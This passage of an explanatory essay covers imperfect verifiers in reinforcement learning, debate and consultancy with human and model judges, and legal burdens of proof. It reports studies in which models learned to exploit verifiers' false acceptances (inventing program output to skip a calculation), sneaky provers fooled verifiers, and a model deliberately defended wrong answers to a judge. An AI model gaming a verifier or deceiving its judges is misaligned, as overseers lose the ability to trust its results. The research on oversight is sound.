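The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so it could hardly have lowered accuracy. It is less clear whether the translator's explanations are easier to check. Kim and Lee found that the explanations became shorter and better structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second of two rounds. But they did not test the explanations on people, and they report the verifier's average scores instead of its error rates.

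Their comparison may also exaggerate the tax. Their loss from the ordinary game was 35 percentage points, compared with 20 in the original experiment. They acknowledge that their prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may have caused much of the loss.

The solver was wrong on 43 per cent of the problems, and a faithful translator has to explain those answers too. During training, Kim and Lee penalize the translator for being especially convincing when the solver's answer is wrong, which they can do only because they know the right answers.

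### When the verdict is the reward

In these games the verifier learns along with the prover. More commonly, developers train a model against a fixed verifier, such as a set of software tests or a program that compares answers with an answer key. The model attempts each problem several times, and training raises the probability of the attempts that scored above the group's average. If the verifier accepts every attempt or rejects every one, the model learns nothing from that problem.

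A common view is that false rejections slow this learning down, while false acceptances teach the model the wrong thing. Researchers have tested this view by adding each kind of error separately.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses random errors, which depend only on whether the answer is right. Its main quantity, J, is 1 minus the false acceptance rate minus the false rejection rate. If J is positive, correct attempts receive more reward on average than incorrect ones, and the model improves. If J is zero, the verdicts carry no information, and if it is negative, the model gets worse.

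They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems, with five runs for each setting. It solved about 12.8 per cent of the test problems before training, and afterwards:

| False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
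| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

In the two directly comparable settings, both with J = 0.3, the model gained 3.2 percentage points with false rejections and 1.8 with false acceptances. The random false acceptances slowed its improvement more than the false rejections did, but they did not teach it anything wrong, since it still improved.

The theory offers an explanation, because it predicts that learning speed is proportional to J divided by the standard deviation of the verdicts. When the model solves 13 per cent of problems, a verifier that rejects 70 per cent of correct attempts accepts about 4 per cent of all attempts, with a standard deviation of 0.19. A verifier that accepts 70 per cent of incorrect attempts accepts 74 per cent of all attempts, with a standard deviation of 0.44. J is the same for both verifiers, so the formula predicts that the model learns 2.3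 times as fast with the false rejections as with the false acceptances. The standard deviations differ because most of the model's attempts are incorrect, so the verifier has many more chances to accept wrongly than to reject wrongly.

Under the same formula, the order reverses once the model is right more than half the time. An overseer training a model that is already good at a task may therefore lose more from random false rejections than from random false acceptances.

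### Does more training make up for the errors?

Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors affect the rate of learning but not its "fate", as long as J is positive. Enough extra training should then make up for a poor verifier. Their runs were too short to confirm this.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the prediction on grade-school mathematics with two small Qwen models, adding false acceptances and false rejections and varying the number of attempts per problem. The loss of accuracy persisted even with much more computation. One possible reason is the penalty developers often apply when a model moves too far from its original behaviour. With this penalty, accuracy in Rad and colleagues' equations settles at a level that depends on J.

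The effect of random errors also depends on how they are grouped. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Python problems and sometimes reversed the verdicts on all attempts at a problem together. At a rate of 20 per cent, average performance was within one percentage point of training without errors, though the uncertainty allows for a loss of nearly three points. These reversals train the model to favour wrong answers on the affected problems, but the verdicts on most problems remain correct. When they reversed the verdicts on individual attempts instead, a rate of only 10 per cent lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864. They also tried unequal rates of the two errors, but say that their design cannot show which error is worse in general.

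### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Real verifiers rarely err at random. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, therefore compared random errors with systematic ones, which depend on some feature of the answer. They used sums of decimal numbers, for which a program can always work out the truth, and built the errors into the verifier themselves. Two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, then trained for 500 steps. Before training they solved about 21 and 16 per cent of the sums. Afterwards they solved:

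| Error built into the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of incorrect answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
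| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With random errors, OLMo lost 13.5 points to false rejections and only 6.1 to false acceptances, contrary to the common view that false acceptances do more harm. Qwen, the other model, lost slightly more to false acceptances.

Systematic errors fit the common view much better. When the verifier rejected a common format, the models learned to avoid it and lost almost no performance. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to reply in Chinese and then improved at the sums, though more slowly.

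When the verifier's false acceptances were systematic, the models learned to produce the wrong answers it accepted. When the verifier accepted any answer within 10 per cent of the true value, its false acceptance rate rose to nearly 100 per cent by about training step 50. Almost every attempt then earned the reward, so the reward did not favour more exact answers.

The two words led to different results because they encouraged different behaviour. A model can begin with "Certainly" and still calculate correctly. But to include "python", the models wrote program-like text and made up its output, so training rewarded them for skipping the calculation. Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern with 51 three-word phrases. Common phrases that usually accompanied correct work led to a plateau, while those that usually accompanied mistakes led to collapse.

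The initial error rate poorly predicted how much the errors harmed training. In one test, the researchers halved the range of wrong answers the verifier accepted, keeping only those on one side of the true value. This lowered the initial false acceptance rate but made the final results worse. In another, a version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so it never triggered the error and learned normally.

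These results give a practical reason to prefer a worst-case guarantee to a low average error rate, because a wrong answer that the verifier accepts can be rare at first and later become the model's usual answer.

### Errors in real verifiers

Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and similarly concluded that, for verifiers in use, whether a model can find and repeat a verifier's error matters more than how often the error occurs at first. They describe several experiments in which models learned to exploit false acceptances by model-based verifiers, and the models' true performance stalled or collapsed.

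But natural false acceptances can also be harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied a standard set of Python problems whose tests accepted some wrong programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. False acceptances did not become more common over 800 training steps, which suggests that the model had not found a way to trigger them.

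False rejections are common in mathematics. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 226,000 answers that a widely used rule-based verifier had marked wrong, and found that 38.5 per cent were correct. An answer counted as correct only if two language models agreed that it was, and a manual check of 200 such answers found one mistake. Most of the false rejections came from differences in wording, formatting or notation.

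False rejections do the most harm early in training. The verifier found no correct attempt on 50 per cent of the problems, but the model had failed every attempt on only 35 per cent. On the other 15 per cent, the model had found a right answer but got no credit for it. These tended to be hard problems, where a rare success is most informative.

Xu and colleagues then trained a small model, TinyV, to review the verifier's rejections, which added about 6 per cent to the training time. For one 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on four tests rose from 51.8 to 54.5 per cent, so the false rejections had lowered the model's final performance as well as slowing its training. But nearly all of the gain came from a test of hard-to-verify answers, where accuracy rose from 58.6 to 68.7 per cent. The average gain on the other three tests was about 0.2 points. Xu and colleagues had also chosen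 training problems that were prone to false rejection, and Gupta and Joshi note that the team did not report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers.

A false rejection can also make a task look harder than it is. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 2,001 programming tasks and judged that the tests for 55 per cent of them could reject a correct solution. In about half of these cases, the tests required behaviour that the task had not asked for. In the original set, the flaw affected 74 per cent of the tasks that the model never solved but only 20 per cent of those it sometimes solved. After the researchers added the missing requirements to the task descriptions, the model solved the repaired tasks about two more times in every eight attempts.

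Most of this evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. In one experiment they describe, random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The effect largely disappeared on newer problems and did not carry over to other model families. When a Qwen model improves despite a bad verifier, the verdicts may therefore contribute little to the improvement.

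### Correcting the reward

If developers know both error rates, they can adjust the reward so that random errors cancel out on average. Suppose the verifier accepts 20 per cent of incorrect answers and rejects 10 per cent of correct ones, so J is 0.7. The developers score each verdict as 1 for acceptance or 0 for rejection, subtract 0.2, and divide by 0.7. An accepted answer then earns about 1.14 and a rejected one about −0.29. Correct answers average 1 and incorrect ones 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. If J is close to zero, however, the division magnifies the remaining noise.

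Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat the false acceptance and false rejection rates separately. One of their corrections needs only the false rejection rate, which they estimate by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a second, small verifier. According to Gupta and Joshi, this correction raised performance from 20.4 to 31.2 when the researchers added false rejections that depended on format. With real verifiers, the corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* also estimates how often verdicts are wrong and adjusts the reward to match.

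Neither method has been tested against false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger. The first also failed in an experiment where the answer key contained the model's own mistakes. A wrong answer in the key causes both false rejection and false acceptance, because the verifier always rejects the right answer and accepts the wrong one.

Egashira and colleagues replaced their flawed verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect verifier on one training step in ten was enough to delay learning where it would otherwise have plateaued. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the models usually kept the feature that triggered false acceptance while also learning to do the sums.

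Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that reward can rise while correctness falls, and that developers generally cannot use what they observe during training to detect the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. They propose auditing some of the answers independently and using the results to correct the reward. In their experiments, partial auditing reduced false acceptances and increased the number of correct answers.

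However, audits can be inconclusive. In the study of programming tasks, language models from two families reviewed 1,854 solutions that had passed the tests. They judged 26 per cent to be wrong and could not determine whether another 37 per cent were right.

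## Trials with fallible human and model judges

In theorems about interactive proofs, the verifier may have little time, but it carries out every check correctly. Real judges make mistakes, as when a person comparing two times on a timetable misreads one, or a model reviewing a solution misses an error that it is capable of finding. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Baotong Zhang, Dean Foster and João Sedoc calculate how such mistakes affect the guarantees against false acceptance and false rejection. Other researchers have measured how often people and models accept false claims and reject true ones after hearing one advocate or two.

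### Checking a conference schedule

Suppose a language model draws up a schedule of ten conference sessions and claims that it contains no conflicts. The claim breaks down into 100 requirements. Each session must fit the hours when its speakers and room are available (10 requirements), and no two sessions may need the same room or the same speaker at once (two requirements for each of the 45 pairs). The organizer picks a requirement at random, such as that Lee's two sessions do not overlap. The model points to the two entries, and the organizer compares the times. If Lee's keynote ends at 10:30 and the panel with Lee starts at 10:15, the check fails and the organizer rejects the schedule.

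Each check that passes adds evidence for the schedule. The organizer accepts the schedule once the evidence reaches a preset threshold, and rejects it if she runs out of rounds first.

The value of a passed check depends on q, the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c, the lowest probability that the organizer performs a check correctly. Zhang and colleagues allow for the worst case, in which every incorrectly performed check ends in a pass. A false claim then fails only if the organizer performs the check correctly and the check exposes the problem. This happens with probability at least c(1 − q), so the claim passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q).

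The evidence starts at 1, and each pass divides it by this last number, which makes it larger. To keep false acceptance to 5 per cent, the organizer accepts when the evidence reaches 20. Two theorems describe the result:

- If the claim is false, the probability that the organizer ever accepts it is at most the chosen 5 per cent, even if the model adapts its answers to everything she has asked.
- If the claim is true, the probability that she accepts it is at least the product, over all the rounds needed, of the chance that the model answers adequately and the chance that she checks correctly. This holds only if she has enough rounds to reach the threshold.

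Every extra check therefore makes a false claim less likely to pass but gives a true one another chance to fail. Suppose that a check passes a false claim half the time (q = 0.5) and that an honest model answers adequately 98 per cent of the time. With a 5 per cent limit on false acceptance, the formulas give:

| Organizer checks correctly | Passes needed | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
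|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 3.1% | 90% |
| 99% | 5 | 3.3% | 86% |
| 95% | 5 | 4.0% | 70% |
| 90% | 6 | 2.8% | 47% |
| 80% | 6 | 4.7% | 23% |

False acceptance stays within the limit in every row, so an unreliable organizer does harm almost entirely by rejecting true claims. If she also wants to accept at least 80 per cent of true claims, she can use five, six or seven checks when she is 99 per cent reliable. When she is 95 per cent reliable, no number of checks meets both targets, because she needs at least five to limit false acceptance, but with more than three she can no longer guarantee accepting 80 per cent of true claims.

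The formulas treat every check the organizer mishandles as a pass if the claim is false and a failure if it is true. If her mistakes all go one way, one of her two error rates is lower than the formulas give. An organizer who is 90 per cent reliable and passes every check she mishandles accepts a true claim at least 89 per cent of the time. If she instead fails every check she mishandles, her false acceptance rate is at most 0.8 per cent.

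The schedule is much harder to check than this example, because a random draw finds a single conflict only one time in 100. An organizer who is 90 per cent reliable needs 332 passes, and the guaranteed chance that she accepts a flawless schedule falls below one in a quadrillion. If four in five of her questions follow up on the model's answers, she needs 1,663 passes, because the model can steer those questions and they add no evidence. With a budget of 20 rounds, she would reject every schedule, good or bad. Checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker, although at her level of reliability she would get about ten wrong.

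Improving a check helps more than adding checks. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of verifying the product of two 20-by-20 matrices. Recalculating the whole product would expose any error, but they assume that a person does this correctly only 94 per cent of the time, which leaves a 6 per cent chance of false acceptance. A quick random test misses half of all wrong products but is much easier. Five such tests limit false acceptance to 3.3 per cent and accept a correct product at least 91 per cent of the time. This advantage depends on how hard the full calculation is assumed to be. If it were half as hard, recalculation would also meet the targets for both false acceptance and acceptance of correct products.

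Nobody has yet measured these reliabilities in people. Measuring an average success rate would not be enough, because c has to hold in every round, even when a model words accurate records so that they are easy to misread.

### Models in both roles

The same three researchers, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, had earlier tested a simpler protocol, prover-verifier deliberation, in *Trust but Verify* (2026). Language models served as both prover and verifier. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five subclaims. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the weakest subclaim, for up to 12 turns. The system treats an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. The verifier follows no evidence threshold, so neither theorem applies, and the results show only how often these models erred.

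They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic fields. The later paper separates the results by whether the prover's first answer was right:

| Prover and verifier | Questions | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
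| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On the science questions, the first two verifiers accepted few wrong answers but also rejected a third to a half of the right ones. For the Gemini pair, 97 per cent of the accepted answers were right, but so were 91 per cent of the others. Acceptance added little information about whether an answer was right because the prover was rarely wrong.

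On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku's acceptance no longer predicted accuracy. It accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, and the answers it accepted were right 15 per cent of the time, seven percentage points less often than the rest. The difference could be due to chance. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not assess. Such a verifier in effect accepts claims beyond its knowledge by default, even if the rules set a different default.

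*Trust but Verify* also reports the effect of a stricter instruction. With the ordinary instructions, Haiku accepted 77 per cent of Sonnet's answers to the science questions, and 84 per cent of the accepted answers were right. These figures and Sonnet's overall accuracy imply that Haiku accepted about half of the wrong answers and 84 per cent of the right ones. Under the stricter instruction, which required at least one challenge before acceptance, it accepted about a third of the wrong answers and 73 per cent of the right ones. The later paper's figures for the same two models, in the table, show even stricter judging, so one run of 198 questions gives only a rough idea of a verifier's error rates.

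In a test closer to the definition of soundness, the researchers told Sonnet the right answer and instructed it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 such defences (6 per cent), and 18 (9 per cent) when Sonnet also knew that the verifier was a smaller model. Both rates are lower than the 15 per cent for Sonnet's sincere mistakes, but this does not show that deliberate deception is easier to detect, because Sonnet made those mistakes on questions that it, and probably Haiku, found hard, whereas the deception test included all the easy ones. The deception test also covered only two sets of instructions, so a prover trained to deceive Haiku might succeed much more often.

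### One advocate

In the experiments with people, the judge usually chooses between two answers after questioning a consultant who argues for one of them, an arrangement called consultancy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a baseline for debate. The judges in that study answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the consultant had read. The consultant could quote short passages and argued for the wrong answer half the time.

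Judges who heard from human consultants, many of them from a university debating team, were right 74 per cent of the time. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge accepted it in 40 per cent of cases. If consultants argued for the right answer in half of all cases, judges rejected it in only about 12 per cent of that half.

With GPT-4 as the consultant, overall accuracy was similar, at 80 per cent, but the pattern of errors was reversed. Judges accepted the wrong answer in 13 per cent of cases and rejected the right one in 26 per cent. Michael and colleagues think that GPT-4 lied so badly that judges often caught it, and that judges never fully trusted it even when it was honest. A model that argues better may therefore reduce false rejections and increase false acceptances, with little change in overall accuracy.

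By 2025 model consultants were persuasive enough to have this effect. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people whether claims about COVID-19 were true, before and after a conversation with GPT-4o. Overall accuracy hardly moved, from 61 to 60 per cent. Their breakdown by the consultant's position shows two large effects that cancel out:

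| Consultant argued for | Conversations | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| The wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

The consultant moved people towards its side by 22 to 24 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. False acceptance, at 63 per cent, was about four times as common as false rejection. When a consultant argued against people who had begun with the right answer, half of them gave it up.

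*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also reports that models persuaded people of falsehoods as easily as of truths when those people had little confidence in their own answer. Models had less success with a falsehood when the person was already confident of the truth. This does little to protect an overseer, who needs an adviser mainly on questions she cannot answer confidently. Even the confident answers in that study were wrong 45 per cent of the time.

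Model judges also lean towards acceptance. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of solutions, and about 60 to 65 per cent of the errors by the best three were false acceptances. These three also rejected some correct solutions to competition mathematics problems because the notation or derivation was unusual.

### A second advocate

When two advocates argue for different answers and the judge must pick one, every mistake is both a false acceptance and a false rejection, so overall accuracy accounts for both kinds of error. There is no default outcome because the judge cannot leave the matter unproved.

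In the trial by Michael and colleagues, judges were right 84 per cent of the time with two human debaters and 74 per cent of the time with one consultant. The debates were also about a third shorter than the sessions with a consultant. With a consultant, 52 per cent of the mistakes arose because a dishonest consultant kept the key evidence from the judge. In the debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46 per cent of the mistakes, and the judge had missed a clear argument in 38 per cent. In a third of the debate mistakes, the judge had ended the debate after one round or straight after changing sides, before anyone could reply. All the debaters could read the whole story, so the trial did not test obfuscated arguments.

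GPT-4 debaters gave no such benefit. Judges were right 78 per cent of the time when two GPT-4 models debated and 80 per cent when one acted as a consultant. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues again hid the text from the judge and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, especially when the debaters had been optimized to persuade. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side. But when the judge could see all the information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

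Rahman and colleagues found that people were right 70 per cent of the time after a debate, ten points more than after a consultation. Debate helped mainly by keeping people from abandoning right answers. Among people who began with a right answer but had little confidence in it, 41 per cent abandoned it after hearing one consultant, compared with 12 per cent after a debate. How often people corrected wrong answers did not differ significantly between the two formats.

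These comparisons depend on a consultant who is wrong half the time, which is more often than in most real use. If people responded the same way to a consultant who was right more than about 70 per cent of the time, they would be more accurate overall with the consultant than with a debate. They would still accept 63 per cent of the consultant's false claims, about twice the rate at which the wrong side won the debates. An overseer would therefore choose the debate over such a consultant if avoiding false acceptance mattered more than overall accuracy.

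In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing about little-known scientific developments. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent, while accuracy with one consultant went from 51 to 49 per cent. The two groups started ten points apart, which makes the comparison less clear, and 58 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

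They also tested models as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72 to 48 per cent. They instructed some judges to start with a true or false belief about the topic. Debate strengthened Claude Sonnet 4's attachment to the belief, so its accuracy rose if the belief was true and fell from 13 to 8 per cent if it was false. A single consultant corrected some false beliefs but undermined more of the true ones.

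### A critic who may agree

Debaters who have to take opposite sides cannot tell the judge that both think an answer is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removes that restriction. A proposer writes a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model, acting as judge, accepts or rejects the solution. Because the judge rules on a single claim, false acceptance and false rejection are again separate errors.

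Their counts give the following approximate error rates. The judge saw the answer alone, the answer with the proposer's argument for it, or both together with a critic:

| Proposer and judge | Wrong accepted: answer alone | With argument | With critic | Right rejected: answer alone | With argument | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 41% | 70% | 47% | 35% | 4% | 1% |
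| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 35% | 49% | 22% | 17% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64% | 61% | 33% | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 40% | 42% | 42% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 32% | 38% | 43% | 21% | 16% | 12% |

The first two rows, from the logic puzzles, show the effect of one advocate most clearly. The proposer's argument helped the judge recognize right answers, so false rejections almost disappeared, but it also made wrong answers more convincing. The critic then reduced false acceptances without bringing the false rejections back.

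In the top three rows, the judges accepted wrong answers about as often as the critics endorsed them. The critics endorsed about 51, 22 and 27 per cent of the wrong answers, and the judges accepted 47, 22 and 33 per cent. The judges depended on the critics, as the theorems on debate depend on the assumption of an honest and able Bob.

The critic made no significant difference to the overall quality of the verdicts in the last two rows. Elasky and colleagues say this is because those critics were no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and because the judges tended to summarize what the critic said without checking it. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. A language model made these assessments from the transcripts, and the explanation is tentative because it rests on five pairs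 of models. For the pairs that benefited from a critic, further rounds of rebuttal after the first critique changed almost nothing.

Two models may help a judge more by trying to resolve their disagreement than by trying to win. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), weak judges were more accurate with this approach than with debate in 10 of 12 conditions. These results cover only overall accuracy, not false acceptance and false rejection separately.

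### More judges, or more confidence

Voting among several judges seems to help when the judges are people. In the trials by Carro and colleagues, people's group votes were right 43 per cent of the time before a debate and 63 per cent afterwards. Discussing the debate before deciding did not help them further. Voting did not significantly improve the accuracy of model panels, and discussion could reduce it. When all the judges on a panel were copies of one model, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, even though judges with right answers reported more confidence. On panels that mixed different models, judges in the minority gave up wrong answers more often than right ones.

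An overseer can also require more confidence before acting on a verdict, which resembles a higher standard of proof. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts in which human judges stated a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61 to 75 per cent, but 72 per cent of the verdicts were excluded. In the debates about science-fiction stories, judges who reported at least 95 per cent certainty were right 88 per cent of the time. Such a threshold leaves most questions to the default outcome, and the verdicts that pass it are still wrong more often than the judges' stated confidence implies.

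## How courts distribute the risk of error

Judges and jurors also make mistakes, and they usually have to give a verdict even when the evidence is poor. Burdens of proof cannot prevent these mistakes, but they influence which side suffers from them. Courts have explained why one side should sometimes bear most of the risk of error, and economists have asked whether the rules achieve what the courts intend.

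### A contract and a killing

In the contract dispute described at the start, each party had the burdens of production and persuasion on the points it raised.

Criminal courts can divide the two burdens between the parties. Prakken and Sartor give the example of a murder trial in which the accused claims self-defence. The prosecution must produce evidence that the accused killed the victim and intended to. It cannot be expected to anticipate every possible defence, so the accused must produce some evidence of self-defence before the court will consider it. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he did not act in self-defence.

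| Issue | Who must produce evidence | Who must persuade | Result if the fact-finder is undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer and acceptance | Plaintiff | Plaintiff | Defendant wins |
| Defendant's insanity | Defendant | Defendant | Plaintiff wins |
| Killing and intent | Prosecution | Prosecution | Acquittal |
| Self-defence | Accused | Prosecution | Acquittal |

If jurors think there is a one-in-three chance that the accused acted in self-defence, they have a reasonable doubt and must acquit him. But if a civil court thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the defendant was insane when she accepted the offer, she loses.

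The burden of production is much easier to meet than the burden of persuasion. Some courts require only a "scintilla" of evidence, and others ask whether reasonable people could disagree about the issue. In a common-law jury trial, the judge uses whichever test applies and can keep an issue from the jury if the evidence fails it.

The tactical burden is a party's practical need to add evidence because it would probably lose if the trial ended now. This burden can move back and forth any number of times. When the accused produces convincing evidence of self-defence, it moves to the prosecution. If the prosecution then calls a witness who saw the accused attack first, it moves back. The burden of production never moves, because the court disregards it once a party has met it. The burden of persuasion does not move either, since the court applies it only at the end of the trial. Lawyers sometimes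 say that the burden of production shifts during a trial, but Prakken and Sartor think they are confusing it with the tactical burden.

How much evidence a party needs to meet a tactical burden depends on who has the burden of persuasion. If two witnesses testify that the defendant accepted the plaintiff's offer, the defendant will probably lose unless she challenges their testimony. But because the plaintiff has the burden of persuasion, the defendant only has to raise enough doubt that acceptance no longer seems more probable than not. She does not have to prove that she refused the offer.

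Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), a legislature cannot make all criminal defendants produce evidence merely because the state has charged them. The legislature may shift this duty to the accused once the state has proved enough to make it fair to ask for an explanation, or if the accused is in a better position to know the facts and the duty would not be oppressive.

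### Why the risk is unequal

*Speiser* concerned a California tax exemption that veterans could claim only if they swore that they did not advocate overthrowing the government by force. If the assessor doubted a claim, the veteran had to prove that he did not advocate this. The Supreme Court held this procedure unconstitutional and said the state had to prove that the veteran had engaged in criminal speech.

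The Court gave two reasons that apply more widely. First, all litigation has a margin of error, and placing the burden on one party reduces that margin for the other. This is appropriate when the other party has an exceptionally important interest at stake, such as a criminal defendant's liberty. Second, the burden affects how people behave before anyone accuses them. A speaker who must prove that his words are lawful will "steer far wider of the unlawful zone", so some lawful speech will go unsaid.

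The US Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970) applied the highest standard of proof, beyond reasonable doubt, to children accused of crimes. A New York judge had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a woman's pocketbook, and ordered him to a training school for 18 months, which could be extended to a total of six years. His lawyer objected that the evidence did not prove the theft beyond reasonable doubt. The judge agreed, but replied, "Our statute says a preponderance and a preponderance it is." Preponderance of the evidence is the American name for the civil standard of more probable than not.

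The Supreme Court reversed the decision. The majority stressed the boy's liberty, the stigma of a finding of guilt, and the public's need to trust that courts do not condemn innocent people. Justice Harlan, who agreed with the result, reasoned that a stricter standard of proof leads to fewer convictions of innocent people and more acquittals of guilty ones, so the choice of standard should depend on how harmful each error is. He thought that neither error was generally worse in a civil suit over money, but that in a criminal trial it was far worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one.

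The US Supreme Court's *Addington v. Texas* (1979) considered the standard for committing someone to a mental hospital indefinitely. It rejected the civil standard because wrongful confinement harms the individual much more than a wrongful release harms the state. But it did not require proof beyond reasonable doubt either, for several reasons:

- Psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never be able to prove that someone is both mentally ill and likely to be dangerous.
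- Doctors, relatives and friends can continue to review a patient's condition, so they have chances to correct a wrongful confinement.
- Someone who needs treatment may suffer if the court wrongly refuses to commit them.

The Court therefore required an intermediate standard, usually called "clear and convincing evidence". The Court's first reason concerned how easily the claim can be proved, rather than the harm from either error. A standard that almost no true claim could meet would protect people from wrongful confinement but deny treatment to many who needed it.

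### Turning the two costs into a threshold

Harlan's argument can be written as a formula. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, given the evidence. Let F be the loss from wrongly finding for the claimant and M the loss from wrongly finding against the claimant, both relative to a correct verdict.

If the court finds for the claimant, the expected cost is (1 − p)F, because the finding is wrong with probability 1 − p. If it finds against the claimant, the expected cost is pM. Finding for the claimant is the cheaper choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means:

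p > F / (F + M)

If the two errors are equally serious, the threshold is 0.5. If a false finding is three times as serious as a missed true claim, the threshold is 0.75, and if it is ten times as serious, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. A threshold of 0.95 implies that a false finding is 19 times as serious.

The standard of proof should depend on the harm of a wrongful conviction relative to the harm of a wrongful acquittal. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, observes that courts often justify the criminal standard by the high stakes, but high stakes also make wrongful acquittals more harmful. If a more serious charge doubles both harms, the threshold stays the same. The majority's emphasis on liberty in *Winship* therefore supports a higher standard only if the threat to liberty makes wrongful convictions more harmful relative to wrongful acquittals.

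The ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions depends on how likely the defendants are to be guilty as well as on the threshold, so a weighting of ten to one does not mean that courts will acquit ten guilty people for every innocent one they convict. Suppose 1,000 defendants each have a 95 per cent chance of being guilty. With a threshold of 0.91, a court convicts them all, including about 50 innocent people. If each has only an 85 per cent chance, the court acquits them all, including about 850 guilty people.

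In the second group, convicting everyone would have produced about 150 errors instead of 850. But if each wrongful conviction counts ten times as much as a wrongful acquittal, those 150 errors are as bad as 1,500 wrongful acquittals. A threshold above 0.5 results in more errors overall but fewer wrongful convictions.

### People who change their behaviour

The formula takes the cases before the court as given. Kaplow objects that the standard of proof also influences what people do, and therefore which cases arise. If courts require less evidence, people face a greater risk of a penalty for harmful acts, so fewer commit them. But the greater risk can also deter people from harmless acts that might look suspicious. A doctor might refuse a high-risk patient, or a company might avoid a useful collaboration that resembles a cartel.

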